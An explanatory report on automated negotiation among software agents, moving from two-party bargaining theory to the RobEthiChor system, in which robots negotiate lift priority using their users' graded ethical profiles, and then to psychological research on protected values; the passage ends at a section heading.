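# Automated negotiation among more than two agents whose users hold conflicting ethical preferences

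## How two software agents negotiate

In automated negotiation, a field of artificial intelligence research, computer programs bargain on behalf of people or organisations, exchanging proposals until they agree on one or give up. Researchers have worked on such programs since the early 1980s, mostly for trade and allocating resources. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, expect them to become necessary wherever people are too slow or too expensive to bargain themselves. Their examples include household devices that renegotiate energy contracts and self-driving cars that settle who goes first at an intersection.

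Who gets to use a lift first is partly an ethical question. One passenger may think that a sick person should go before someone who is late, while another thinks that whoever arrived first should go. In a small, recent line of research, researchers have built robots that negotiate in pairs over such preferences. The problem is harder when three robots are waiting for the same lift, and the terms used to describe it come from ordinary bargaining between two parties.

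### Outcomes and preferences

An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and can act on them. A negotiating agent acts for a user and holds some representation of what that user wants. The matters the agents have to settle are called issues, and each issue has a list of possible values.

Suppose a customer and a plumber each have an agent arrange a repair. The agents negotiate two issues, price and time. The price can be €60, €80 or €100, and the visit can be in the morning, afternoon or evening. Each combination of a price and a time is a possible outcome, so the outcome space contains 3 × 3 = 9 outcomes. An offer is a proposal to settle on one of them.

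Each agent needs a way to compare outcomes. A ranking works for nine possible outcomes, but rankings soon become unwieldy as the number grows, as Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) note in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*. Most researchers instead use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the user prefers it. The function is usually additive. The agent scores each issue separately from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight for that issue's importance, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1.

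The customer in the example wants a low price and an evening visit, and cares more about the price (weight 0.6) than the time (0.4). The plumber wants a high price and a morning visit, and cares more about the time (0.7) than the price (0.3). Both score their favourite value on each issue at 1, the middle value at 0.5 and the worst at 0. An evening visit for €80 therefore scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70 for the customer and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15 for the plumber.

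| Outcome | Customer's utility | Plumber's utility | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60, evening | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| €60, afternoon | 0.80 | 0.35 | yes |
| €60, morning | 0.60 | 0.70 | yes |
| €80, evening | 0.70 | 0.15 | no |
| €80, afternoon | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| €80, morning | 0.30 | 0.85 | yes |
| €100, evening | 0.40 | 0.30 | no |
| €100, afternoon | 0.20 | 0.65 | no |
| €100, morning | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |

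The additive form is simple, but it cannot express preferences in which the value of one issue depends on another. For example, no pair of weights can represent a customer who would pay €100 for an evening visit but not for a visit at any other time.

Splitting the difference on both issues gives €80 in the afternoon, worth 0.50 to each side. Both sides would do better with €60 in the morning, because each gives way on the issue it cares less about. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another. Five of the nine outcomes are Pareto optimal, including €60 in the morning. But Pareto optimality is a weak standard, since it doesn't depend on how the gains are shared. For example, €60 in the evening is also Pareto optimal, though it leaves the plumber with nothing.

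Each side also has an alternative if the talks fail. Say the customer could call another tradesman, an option worth 0.35, and the plumber could take another job worth 0.40. These utilities are their reservation values, and each agent should refuse any offer below its own. Together, the two values form the disagreement point, (0.35, 0.40). *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols* (Festen, 2018) lists "outside option", "threat point" and "best alternative to negotiated agreement" among the other names for the same idea.

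Only two outcomes in the table, €60 in the morning and €80 in the afternoon, clear both reservation values. If the plumber's other job had been worth 0.75, no outcome would have cleared both, and the right result would have been no deal.

A better fallback also lets an agent make riskier offers that it values more. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) gives the example of someone who has time to propose just one restaurant to a friend. Sushi is worth 0.9 to the proposer, but the friend will accept it with a probability of only 0.2. Italian food is worth 0.5 and has a 0.4 chance of acceptance, while fast food is worth 0.3 and has a 0.9 chance. Without a fallback, the best proposal is fast food, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, compared with 0.20 for Italian and 0.18 for sushi. If the proposer has a meal worth 0.2 in the freezer, the best proposal is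 sushi, at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, compared with 0.32 for Italian and 0.29 for fast food.

### The alternating offers protocol

A protocol is the set of rules for who may act when, which actions are allowed and when the negotiation ends. The standard protocol for two parties is the alternating offers protocol, which Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues (2017) describe in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*.

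1. One agent opens with an offer.
2. The other agent accepts it, rejects it and makes a counter-offer, or walks away.
3. Acceptance ends the negotiation with that offer as the agreement. Walking away ends it without one.
4. After a counter-offer the roles swap, and the first agent faces the same choice.
5. The exchange goes on until somebody accepts or walks away, or until a deadline passes. The deadline may be a number of rounds or a time on the clock. If it passes without agreement, each side gets its reservation value.

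The agents exchange only offers and replies. Some researchers have designed richer protocols, called argumentation-based negotiation, in which an agent can also give reasons for an offer or a refusal. Such an agent has to interpret and evaluate arguments as well as offers, and may have to revise its beliefs in response.

Economists analysed alternating offers before computer scientists adopted the protocol. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces the theory to John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950 and Ariel Rubinstein's in 1982. In Rubinstein's model, two people divide a dollar, and both lose by waiting. Suppose each round of delay cuts the dollar's value by 10%, and let x be the share the proposer can claim. The other person could wait one round and then claim x, which is worth 0.9x today, so they will accept any share of at least 0.9x. The proposer offers exactly that, so 1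 − x = 0.9x, and x is about 0.53. The first proposer asks for 53 cents, and the other person accepts at once. This reasoning works because each person knows exactly what the other wants and how impatient the other is, but software agents seldom know either.

### Strategies and private preferences

An agent's strategy determines which offers it makes and which it accepts. The protocol leaves these choices open, so two agents under the same protocol may follow quite different strategies, and neither has to disclose its own.

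In a simple kind of strategy, the agent concedes by lowering its target utility from a high starting point as the deadline approaches. It accepts any offer that meets the target and otherwise proposes one close to it. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, sets out a range of tactics for making and evaluating offers, and these time-dependent ones became among the best known in the field. Aydoğan and colleagues used a version with the target 1 − t^0.5, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. Researchers call this a Conceder because most of the drop comes early. The target falls to 0.68 after a tenth of the time and to 0.29 by the halfway mark.

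In the repair example, both agents follow this rule and take turns at every tenth of the available time. Each agent offers the outcome with the lowest utility for itself that still meets its target, and never goes below its reservation value. The customer's agent opens with €60 in the evening, worth 1.00 to its user. This offer is worth nothing to the plumber's agent, which has a target of 0.68 by its first turn, so it rejects the offer and proposes €60 in the morning, worth 0.70 to it. That proposal gives the customer 0.60, which is above the customer's target of 0.55 by then, so the customer's agent accepts. The deal, reached in three turns, is Pareto optimal.

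A more stubborn agent can use the target 1 − t², which hardly moves at first and drops steeply near the end. Tactics that hold out like this are known as Boulware, and *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time Sensitive Domains* places them in the same family as the Conceder. If both agents follow this rule on the same timetable, each repeats its favourite outcome for the first few turns. The plumber's agent then tries €80 in the morning and €100 in the afternoon, and the customer's agent answers with evening visits at €80 and then €100. On the last turn before the deadline, the customer's agent accepts €80 in the afternoon. Both users end up with 0.50, although €60 in the morning, which neither agent proposed, would have given them 0.60 and 0.70.

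The agents missed it because neither could see the other's column of the table. An agent normally knows only its own user's utility function and reservation value. It also has some reason to keep them private, since an opponent who knows the lowest offer an agent will accept can make exactly that offer. Much of the research on two-party negotiation therefore concerns opponent modelling, or using the other side's offers to estimate its preferences or which offers it is likely to accept.

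It is not clear how much opponent modelling helps, despite the effort spent on it. A strategy called MiCRO does not use it. The agent ranks all outcomes from best to worst for its own user and moves one step down the list only when the opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that MiCRO came second among 15 entrants in the 2023 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual tournament for such programs. The researchers who devised MiCRO took results of this kind as a sign that the tournament's test problems may be too simple. The strategy is convenient because it needs only a ranking of the outcomes, not exact utilities.

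Even a ranking is hard to obtain from some users. In most experiments, researchers give the agent its utility function, but a deployed agent has to learn it from a person and may end up negotiating well for preferences that person does not have. Baarslag and colleagues point out that people are often unwilling or unable to answer long questionnaires about what they want, and that their answers change with how a choice is described. The same outcome can look better or worse depending on whether a person sees it as a gain or a loss.

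Language models have changed the form of these exchanges. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) contrasts earlier agents, which used predefined utility functions and no language, with models that learn to bargain in words while each side holds private information. The newer agents can say more to each other, but the distinction between protocol and strategy still applies, and they still need some account of what the user wants.

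### One joint agreement or many separate deals

Negotiation among three or more parties can mean making several separate deals or one deal that everyone must accept. A plumber who arranges separate visits with three customers keeps the other two deals if one customer backs out. But if three flatmates have to agree on a single time for the plumber to come and one refuses every time on offer, none of them gets a visit.

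Festen observes that researchers use "multiparty" and "multilateral" interchangeably, and proposes to separate them. Festen calls any negotiation with more than two participants multiparty, including a marketplace where buyers and sellers only deal in pairs, and reserves "multilateral" for parties with similar roles who seek one joint agreement, such as friends planning a holiday together. *A Digital Marketplace Combining WS-Agreement, Service Negotiation Protocols and Heterogeneous Services* (2023) instead applies "multilateral" to a single customer who bargains with several competing providers, an arrangement close to a reverse auction. Baarslag, Elfrink and colleagues (2021), in *Bargaining Chips*, describe a similar procurement setting, in which a coordinator combines several deals, and call it "one-to-many".

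Here, a multilateral negotiation means three or more parties seeking a single joint agreement. In *Multilateral Mediated Negotiation Protocols with Feedback*, Aydoğan, Hindriks and Jonker give the example of three political parties negotiating a new regulation, who must all agree on the final text.

The difference also affects the fallback. When an agent negotiates several separate deals, each open negotiation is a backup for the others, and Florijn and colleagues suggest treating it as a reservation value that the agent receives with some probability. The flatmates have no such backup within their negotiation. Each agent must find an offer that meets everyone's reservation value, usually knowing only its own. Protocols for larger groups exist, but most were developed and tested on ordinary interests such as prices and schedules.

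Ethical preferences add a different kind of difficulty. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that current negotiation techniques mostly concern economic gains and assume that preferences are well defined and measurable on a common scale. The customer and the plumber fit that assumption, since each could trade a worse time for a better price. It is less clear what a person who believes that the sick should go first would accept in exchange for letting someone else go ahead. Researchers have made robots negotiate over such beliefs, but the method handled only two users at a time, as Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*. How the protocol and the way agents represent their users' wishes must change when three or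 more parties have to agree on an ethical matter is still an open question.

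## Two robots that negotiate over their users' ethical preferences

RobEthiChor is software that lets two robots negotiate over whose user should go first when both need the same lift, corridor or tool. Memon, Filippone and colleagues explain how it works and report tests on real robots in *RobEthiChor*, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 2026. They knew of no earlier system that negotiated on the basis of its users' own ethical profiles. Earlier robots with some form of ethical reasoning mostly followed principles that their designers had chosen, such as Asimov's laws of robotics.

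Some of the same researchers had sketched the idea in 2023, in a four-page paper by Memon, Scoccia and colleagues. *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* describes two hypothetical self-driving cars competing for the nearest parking space at a hospital, each with a passenger who has an emergency. Each car holds a list of its passenger's ethical principles, ranked from most to least important, and looks for an offer that respects the most important of them and that the other car would also accept. Because a ranking doesn't show how to weigh one important principle against several lesser ones, the paper suggests a choice of tactics, such as protecting the top principles first or protecting as many as possible. The researchers did not build the system then. RobEthiChor replaces the ranking with numerical grades, which a robot can add up.

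The negotiation software is a layer on top of a robot's ordinary controller. The controller divides a goal, such as taking a passenger to a departure gate, into tasks and carries them out. It starts a negotiation only when it detects that another robot needs the same thing at the same time. Afterwards, it continues the task, waits, or plans another way to reach the goal.

### Hard and soft ethics

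RobEthiChor separates hard ethics, the rules that authorities set for a given domain, from soft ethics, the preferences of individuals. A robot always follows the hard rules and negotiates only over what they leave open. Autili and colleagues describe hard ethics as an envelope around what a system may do, with several defensible choices inside it. For example, a safety rule might allow only one wheelchair in a lift at a time without specifying which passenger goes first.

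Both terms come from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who uses "hard ethics" a little differently. In *Soft ethics, the governance of the digital and the General Data Protection Regulation* (Floridi, 2018), soft ethics applies once a person or company complies with the law, which fits the robots' case. Hard ethics comes before the law and helps to shape it. A debate over whether airports should have to give priority to disabled passengers would be hard ethics in Floridi's sense. In the robotics papers, hard ethics means the binding rule that comes out of such a debate.

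### Ethical profiles and active conditions

Memon and colleagues illustrate the method with an airport where robots take passengers in wheelchairs to their gates. Each lift has room for one wheelchair and its robot. Passengers use a phone app to give the robot two kinds of information.

The first is an ethical profile, a set of dispositions such as "give precedence to injured people". The user grades how much each disposition matters in a given context, on a scale of 1 to 5 in the tests. The grades can differ from place to place, and the robot switches to the relevant set when the context changes.

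The second is the user's status, a list of conditions such as being elderly or injured, each marked true or false. Each true condition activates the matching disposition. The robot can also collect relevant facts itself. For instance, passengers scan their boarding cards so that it can track changes to their flights.

One of the passengers in the example is Alice, an athlete with an injured leg, who has these grades:

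| Condition | Disposition: give precedence to | Alice's grade at the airport | Alice's grade at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| Injured | injured people | 3 | 4 |
| Boarding emergency | people in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| Travelling with a pet | people travelling with a pet | 2 | not applicable |
| Reduced oxygen | people with serious medical conditions | not applicable | 3 |

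Alice's grade for injured people applies to Alice's own injury as well as anyone else's. The profile has no separate entry for self-interest, so Alice can claim priority only for reasons that would also apply to a stranger.

RobEthiChor takes the user's ethical profile as given. Memon and colleagues point to other work that builds such profiles from questionnaires, product reviews or social media activity. They chose to represent a profile as a list of graded dispositions because a robot can calculate with it and a user can understand it, and they do not present it as a general way to represent people's ethics.

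### Ethical impact as a sum of grades

To judge how strong somebody's claim to the lift is, a robot adds up the grades of all the dispositions that the person's conditions activate. Memon and colleagues call the total the ethical impact. Written as a formula, the impact of a set of conditions S, judged by the profile of user R, is

I_R(S) = the sum of R's grades for every disposition that S activates.

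By Alice's airport grades, a passenger who is elderly and has a boarding emergency scores 2 + 5 = 7, and one whose only condition is an injury scores 3. The full definition also allows negative entries, so the robot subtracts a grade if carrying out a task works against that disposition. If the robots are contesting several tasks at once, the robot adds up the impacts of all of them. The lift example needs neither rule.

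Adding the grades settles the question that the 2023 ranking left open, but it also means that enough minor considerations can always outweigh a major one. By Alice's grades, an elderly passenger with a pet scores 4 and goes ahead of an injured passenger, who scores 3. Alice could reverse this by grading injuries at 5, but because 5 is the top grade, no disposition can take priority over every combination of lesser ones.

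### Offers and the acceptance rule

The robots follow the alternating offers protocol, but their offers differ from those of the customer and the plumber. In every offer, each robot proposes that its own user should go first and lists conditions that support the claim. Only the list changes from one offer to the next.

1. One robot claims the lift for its user and discloses one of the user's active conditions.
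2. The receiving robot scores the disclosed condition with its own user's profile. It then scores all of its own user's active conditions with the same profile.
3. If the sender's score is higher, the receiver accepts, and the sender's user goes first.
4. If the sender's score is equal or lower, the receiver rejects the offer and makes a claim for its own user, again disclosing one condition.
5. The robots continue to take turns, and each adds one more condition every time it makes an offer. A robot with nothing left to disclose sends an empty offer, so that it can still receive the other's. When both have run out, the negotiation ends without agreement.

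The utility of an offer to the receiver R is therefore

U = I_R(conditions the sender has disclosed) − I_R(all of R's own conditions),

and the receiver accepts only if U is greater than 0. The comparison is lopsided at first, because the receiver sets everything it knows about its own user against the little it has learned about the other. Memon and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a robot knows its own user's full status from the start. It also means that a sender has to reveal enough to outweigh the receiver's whole case, even if the receiver has revealed almost nothing.

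The agents in the repair example reached a deal because they lowered their targets over time. A RobEthiChor robot has a fixed threshold, which is the score of its own user's full status. The other side's score normally rises towards that threshold as more facts come out. The robots also cannot compromise, because the negotiation can only fail or settle which user goes first.

Disclosing conditions one at a time is meant to protect privacy. The robots exchange only conditions, never profiles, and a user can withhold any condition. Each robot first discloses the conditions that activate its most highly graded dispositions. It uses its own user's grades because it cannot see the other profile, so it may disclose facts that carry little weight with the receiver.

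### Alice and Bob at the lift

Alice is injured and anxious about flying. The other passenger, Bob, is elderly and late for a flight that is about to board. Their robots arrive at the same lift, and Bob's robot makes the first offer.

1. Bob's robot discloses that Bob is elderly. By Alice's grades this is worth 2, while Alice's own conditions are worth 4. The utility is 2 − 4 = −2, so Alice's robot rejects the offer.
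2. Alice's robot discloses the injury. Bob's robot has meanwhile detected a gate change for the flight, and it rejects the offer too.
3. Bob's robot discloses the boarding emergency as well as Bob's age. By Alice's grades the two are worth 2 + 5 = 7. The utility is now 7 − 4 = 3, so Alice's robot accepts.

Bob takes the lift, and Alice waits for it to return or looks for another one. Alice's total of 4 includes 3 for her injury, which leaves 1 for her fear of flying, a disposition missing from the published table of grades. Without that 1, the two utilities would be −1 and 4, and the robot would still give the same replies.

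Bob's robot disclosed more than it needed to. The emergency alone is worth 5 to Alice, which is more than 4, so an opening offer that mentioned only the emergency would have succeeded without revealing Bob's age.

In a second version, the same two people meet in a narrow hospital corridor, and Alice goes first. Alice now has low oxygen as well as an injury, which comes to 4 + 3 = 7 by Alice's hospital grades. Bob's age is still worth 2, and Bob no longer has a flight to catch, so Alice's robot has no reason to give way. Bob's hospital profile puts an injured person's medical needs ahead of Bob's own treatment, so Bob's robot accepts.

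### No comparison between one user's grades and another's

When Alice's robot compares 7 with 4, both numbers come from Alice's profile. Each robot makes such decisions without using the other user's grades, so neither ever compares a 5 from Alice with a 5 from Bob.

The method therefore works even if the two users mean different things by their grades. If Alice had doubled every grade, the utilities would be −4 and 6 instead of −2 and 3, and her robot would still reject the first offer and accept the last. A user cannot gain influence over the other robot by feeling more strongly about everything or by using bigger numbers.

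It also means the negotiation produces no overall score for an outcome. Memon and colleagues relate their utility function to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that brings about the most good overall. A utilitarian calculation would have to combine what is at stake for Alice and for Bob, but RobEthiChor uses each user's profile only to decide whether that user should give way.

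### When both users would yield

This can go wrong when two people are each willing to let the other go first. Suppose Carla is injured and Dev is elderly, and neither has any other active condition. Carla grades elderly people at 4 and injured people at 3, and Dev grades them the other way round, so each believes the other has the stronger claim.

If Carla's robot makes the first offer, it discloses the injury. Dev's robot scores the injury at 4 and Dev's age at 3, so it accepts and Carla takes the lift. If Dev's robot goes first, it discloses Dev's age, Carla's robot makes the same calculation, and Dev takes the lift. The outcome depends on which robot makes the first offer, even though the two people and their beliefs are the same in both cases.

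The first offer decides the outcome here because each side needs to disclose only one condition. Now suppose that Dev is also late. Carla grades injury at 5, age at 4 and lateness at 3, so her robot gives way only once it knows both Dev's age and his lateness, which together are worth 7 against 5 for her injury. Dev grades injury at 5 and the other two at 2 each, so his robot gives way as soon as it learns of Carla's injury, which is worth 5 against 4 for his two conditions. Carla now gets the lift first even if Dev's robot makes the first offer, because the negotiation ends before his robot discloses his second condition. When both users would yield, the lift goes to the one whose robot needs fewer disclosures to persuade the other, and the order of offers matters only if both need the same number.

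In all of these cases, the person who goes first would have let the other go first, given all the facts. Memon and colleagues aim for agreements that satisfy the ethical beliefs of all parties, but the acceptance rule guarantees only that the outcome fits the profile of the user who gives way. The winner's robot may never receive the information that would have made it yield.

### When neither user would yield

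The negotiation can fail for two reasons. The first is that each profile may favour its own user, as when an injured passenger puts injuries first and an elderly passenger puts age first. The second is that the scores may tie, which is a failure because the rule requires a utility above zero. Two passengers whose only active condition is being elderly will always tie, whatever grades they have chosen.

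The robots then apply a default rule that Memon and colleagues place under hard ethics, such as first-come-first-served. The robot that arrived first uses the lift, and the other waits, finds an alternative or changes its plan. An emergency or an instruction from the organisation that runs the building can override the negotiation at any stage.

First-come-first-served is the disagreement point of this negotiation, so if the robots fail to agree, the one whose user arrived first gets the lift. The acceptance rule ignores this. The customer and the plumber each refused any offer worth less than their alternative, but a robot whose user arrived first still accepts any claim that scores higher than its user's own. This makes sense for a system that acts on ethical preferences, since people may believe that somebody else should go first even when that is worse for them.

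However, the default favors users who think that arriving first should decide the matter, because it settles every failed negotiation their way.

### Tests with ten invented users

Memon and colleagues installed the software on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled robots used in research. They made up ten personas, each with a short description, a set of active conditions, and grades for an airport and a hospital. The personas drew on a common list of 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions.

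Ten personas form 45 different pairs. The researchers ran each pair four times in each context, which makes 180 runs per context.

| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| Runs that ended without agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |
| Runs completed in under 0.8 seconds | 83.9% | 91.1% |

The four runs for each pair always had the same result, so the percentages describe 45 cases per context. The robots reached agreement for 35 pairs at the airport and 33 at the hospital. The result differed between the two places for 16 pairs, which confirms that the context-specific grades affect the outcome.

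Alice and Bob were among the ten personas. At the airport, their profiles led to a different result from the worked example. Neither would give way, and the negotiation ended without agreement. At the hospital, Alice won, as in the example.

The repeated runs also varied which robot opened, and this never affected the result. So none of the pairs among these ten personas can have been in the position of Carla and Dev, where each side would yield after the same number of disclosures. The acceptance rule still allows this problem, though, and it would occur more often in a population with more generous users.

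One researcher worked out the expected result for each pair by hand from the personas' profiles and conditions, and a second researcher checked the answers independently. The robots' results matched these answers in every run. Since the answers came from the same profiles that the robots used, the match is good evidence that the software applies the method correctly, but little evidence about whether real passengers would accept the decisions. Memon and colleagues had no profiles from real users, and list a study of how people respond to the system as future work.

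A higher agreement rate would not necessarily mean a better system, because no agreement is the expected result when neither user is willing to yield. The rates also depend on which personas the researchers invented and how they graded each one's dispositions. Memon and colleagues add that a scale from 1 to 5 leaves little room for differences between scores, which may have reduced the number of agreements.

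### How long a negotiation takes

The robots took 0.672 seconds on average to negotiate for the ten personas, and never more than 1.069 seconds, which is short compared with a wait for a lift.

Memon and colleagues then generated random users with much longer profiles, and varied the share of conditions that were active. Each condition activated exactly one disposition. On the robots, the average times in seconds were:

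| Share of conditions active | 25 dispositions | 50 dispositions | 100 dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 1.38 | 2.74 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.69 | 5.27 |
| 75% | 2.08 | 4.46 | 7.82 |
| 100% | 2.96 | 6.27 | 11.5 |

The length of the profile has little effect in itself on negotiation time. With about 25 active conditions, a negotiation takes 2.96 seconds for a profile of 25 dispositions, 2.69 for 50 and 2.74 for 100. The time goes into sending offers back and forth over the wireless network, and more active conditions tend to mean more offers. Negotiation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Moving the negotiation software from the robots to a faster external computer cut the longest average in the table from 11.5 to 6.25 seconds.

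The slowest settings are unrealistic for two people at a lift. None of the personas had more than 8 active conditions, and a user with 100 would have to be, for instance, both a child and elderly. RobEthiChor has no deadline, but Memon and colleagues suggest adding one and having the robots disclose everything as it approaches. The robots could also disclose several conditions in each offer. Either change would save time but reveal more about the users.

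Based on this evidence, Memon and colleagues call the approach scalable, meaning that it can handle more information about two users. They did not test it with more than two users.

### Only two robots at a time

Each negotiation in RobEthiChor has one sender and one receiver, so a single acceptance settles it. With a third robot at the lift, one receiver might accept a claim that the other rejects, and the rule does not determine which robot should go first. Reichert and colleagues have since used the same acceptance rule in a single robot that serves several people, but they also tested it only on pairs.

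Memon and colleagues describe their work as a first step that covers two robots with one user each, and leave fair resource allocation among larger groups outside its scope. They plan a version that balances conflicting ethical preferences among multiple agents, and say that extending the approach to multilateral settings is necessary "to comprehensively assess its scalability and effectiveness".

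## How ethical preferences differ from interests

RobEthiChor adds up graded ethical beliefs much as the customer's agent added up its user's wishes about price and time. Whether ethical beliefs can be added up this way depends on what kind of preferences they are.

An ethical preference is a preference about how people should act, or how someone or something should be treated, that does not depend on what its holder stands to gain. Suppose a passenger with a broken leg wants to use the lift first. This preference is self-interested if the reason is that standing is tiring, but ethical if the reason is a belief that injured people should go first. The passenger would keep the ethical preference after the leg healed. Until then, both preferences may favour the same outcome, so an outsider often cannot tell which one the passenger holds.

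Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, sorts goals by two questions: whether they concern the holder's own behaviour or other people's, and whether they depend on what other people want. Applied to the lift, the four kinds look like this:

| | About the holder's own behaviour | About other people's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on what others want | Altruistic: I'll let Bob go first, because Bob wants to catch a flight | Moral: everyone should let Bob go first, because Bob wants to catch a flight |
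| Does not depend on what others want | Self-interested: I want to go first | Moralistic: everyone should go in order of arrival, whether they like it or not |

This report counts all goals except self-interested ones as ethical preferences. Baron, a utilitarian, uses the label "moralistic" critically, since such goals can stop people from getting what they want without helping anyone else. Baron also classes goals about fair distribution as moralistic, which people who value fairness for its own sake would reject.

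A bystander can have an ethical preference, because such a preference need not involve its holder's own situation. Somebody who always takes the stairs may still care who gets the lift first, whereas a neighbour has no obvious stake in what a customer pays a plumber. When robots negotiate over the lift, only the people waiting have agents, so a bystander's view has no representative. Whether it should have one is debatable. Baron discusses a vaccine that would prevent a serious disease but harm a few of the people who receive it, and asks whether an analysis of the vaccine should count the discomfort of citizens who dislike putting some people at risk to help others. Baron answers that a mere opinion about what should happen doesn't count, but caring about it does, although there may be reasons to discount goals that rest on false beliefs or interfere with other people's lives.

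### Weights, priorities and prohibitions

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three lift timetables, and one user believes that patients in pain should not have to wait.

| Timetable | Wait for a patient in pain | Total wait for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| B | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| C | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The user's agent could apply the belief as a weight. If each minute of a patient's wait counts as much as three minutes of anybody else's, the weighted waits under timetables A, B and C total 63, 42 and 35, so the agent chooses C. It could instead give the patient lexical priority, comparing the patient's wait first and the other waits only to break a tie, in which case it chooses A. Or it could apply a constraint, such as a rule that no patient in pain may wait more than five minutes, and choose the best timetable for everyone else among those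 that comply, which is B.

With only these three timetables, an agent with the right weight can reproduce any of the choices. It chooses B with a weight of 5 and A with a weight of 11. But these weights stop reproducing the choices when the options change. If the hospital adds a timetable with a wait of 6 minutes for the patient and 5 for everyone else, an agent with a weight of 5 switches to it, although it breaks the five-minute rule. If the hospital adds one with waits of 30 seconds for the patient and 70 minutes for everyone else, lexical priority requires that timetable, but an agent with a weight of 11 stays with A. If C is the only timetable left, an agent with a constraint has to refuse it, but the others may accept it.

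Utility functions are more flexible than weighted sums because they can assign any number to any outcome. With a finite list of outcomes, an agent can represent lexical priority by assigning utilities in that order, and a constraint by giving every forbidden outcome a utility below the reservation value. Lexical priority becomes impossible to represent only if both waits can take any value. Each possible wait for the patient would then need its own range of utilities to rank the possible values of the other wait, and the number line does not contain enough non-overlapping ranges. This hardly matters for a lift, because an agent can round waits to the nearest second.

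Risk causes a more practical problem. If breaking the rule has infinite negative utility, so does a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it, which leaves the agent able to do almost nothing. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that people who refuse every trade seem to assign infinite utility to what they protect, and doubt that the idea is coherent. An infinite value also outweighs everybody else's in a group total. But if the penalty is finite, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, so the rule is no longer a prohibition.

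### Experiments on protected values

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) called values "protected" if people refuse to trade them off against other things, especially money. They proposed that these values come from rules about actions, so that people care about taking part in a wrong as well as about its results.

Lim and Baron tested this by asking 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States to judge 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. In 54.5% of the answers, the students said the action should not be allowed under any circumstances. The researchers had picked actions likely to get this reaction, so the figure doesn't show how common prohibitions are in general. A more informative comparison is between these answers and those of students who opposed an action but would allow it for a great enough benefit.

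| Statement about the action | Agreement among those who would allow it for a great enough benefit | Agreement among those who would never allow it |
|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 50% | 36% |
| It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does it | 51% | 84% |
| It would be wrong even where everyone accepted it | 62% | 87% |
| People must try to stop it, even if they see no such duty | 58% | 83% |
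| Those who say it is necessary are serving their own interests | 60% | 85% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with a weighted sum, in which doubling a harm normally makes it count for more. The last row suggests that negotiation could be difficult, because people with protected values tend to see the other side's position as selfish.

If such values are about actions, it may matter whether an agent agrees to an outcome or merely lets it happen. Baron describes an experiment in which people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill the child. Most people would refuse the vaccine even if its risk was well below 9 in 10,000, and the reluctant ones tolerated about 5 in 10,000 on average. Some explained that they would be more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for one from failing to vaccinate. A user who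 thinks this way might accept first-come-first-served as the default after a failed negotiation, yet object if their own robot had agreed to the same result. A utility function that scores only the final outcome gives both cases the same score.

The evidence on actions is mixed, though. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that, in experiments with environmental scenarios, protected values were associated more with duties to act than with prohibitions. People who held them strongly also gave the same answers whether the researchers described the outcomes positively or negatively, while the answers of people with few such values changed with the description.

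### Absolutes that bend

People may call a value absolute because they haven't thought of the exceptions. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. The students said 57% of the actions were unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked to imagine a benefit that would justify each of these, they could do so about half the time, but they changed their original answer in only 10% of cases. In a later experiment with different questions, some people had to look for exceptions to half of the items. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for those items and stayed about the same for the rest.

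People who rule out a trade-off on ethical grounds may still accept it when harm is very unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for instance, wipe out a wild plant. Some held a protected value, meaning they said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, they still approved it in 43% of cases if the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and in 7.5% if it was 1 in 10. For people without a protected value, the figures were 86% and 34%.

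Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems too strong for the first experiment, in which people kept nine out of ten absolute answers after questioning. The wheat results suggest more specifically that many people who state a prohibition are willing to ignore a tiny risk of breaking it. A constraint with a cut-off, such as "no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance", would fit their answers better than an infinite penalty. But an agent would have to ask about risk to discover this, since the same person's answer to a general question sounds absolute.

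The results also depend on how researchers measure preferences. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reports that people with protected values paid less attention to quantities when asked one way, as in earlier studies, but not when asked another way.

### Options that a person cannot rank

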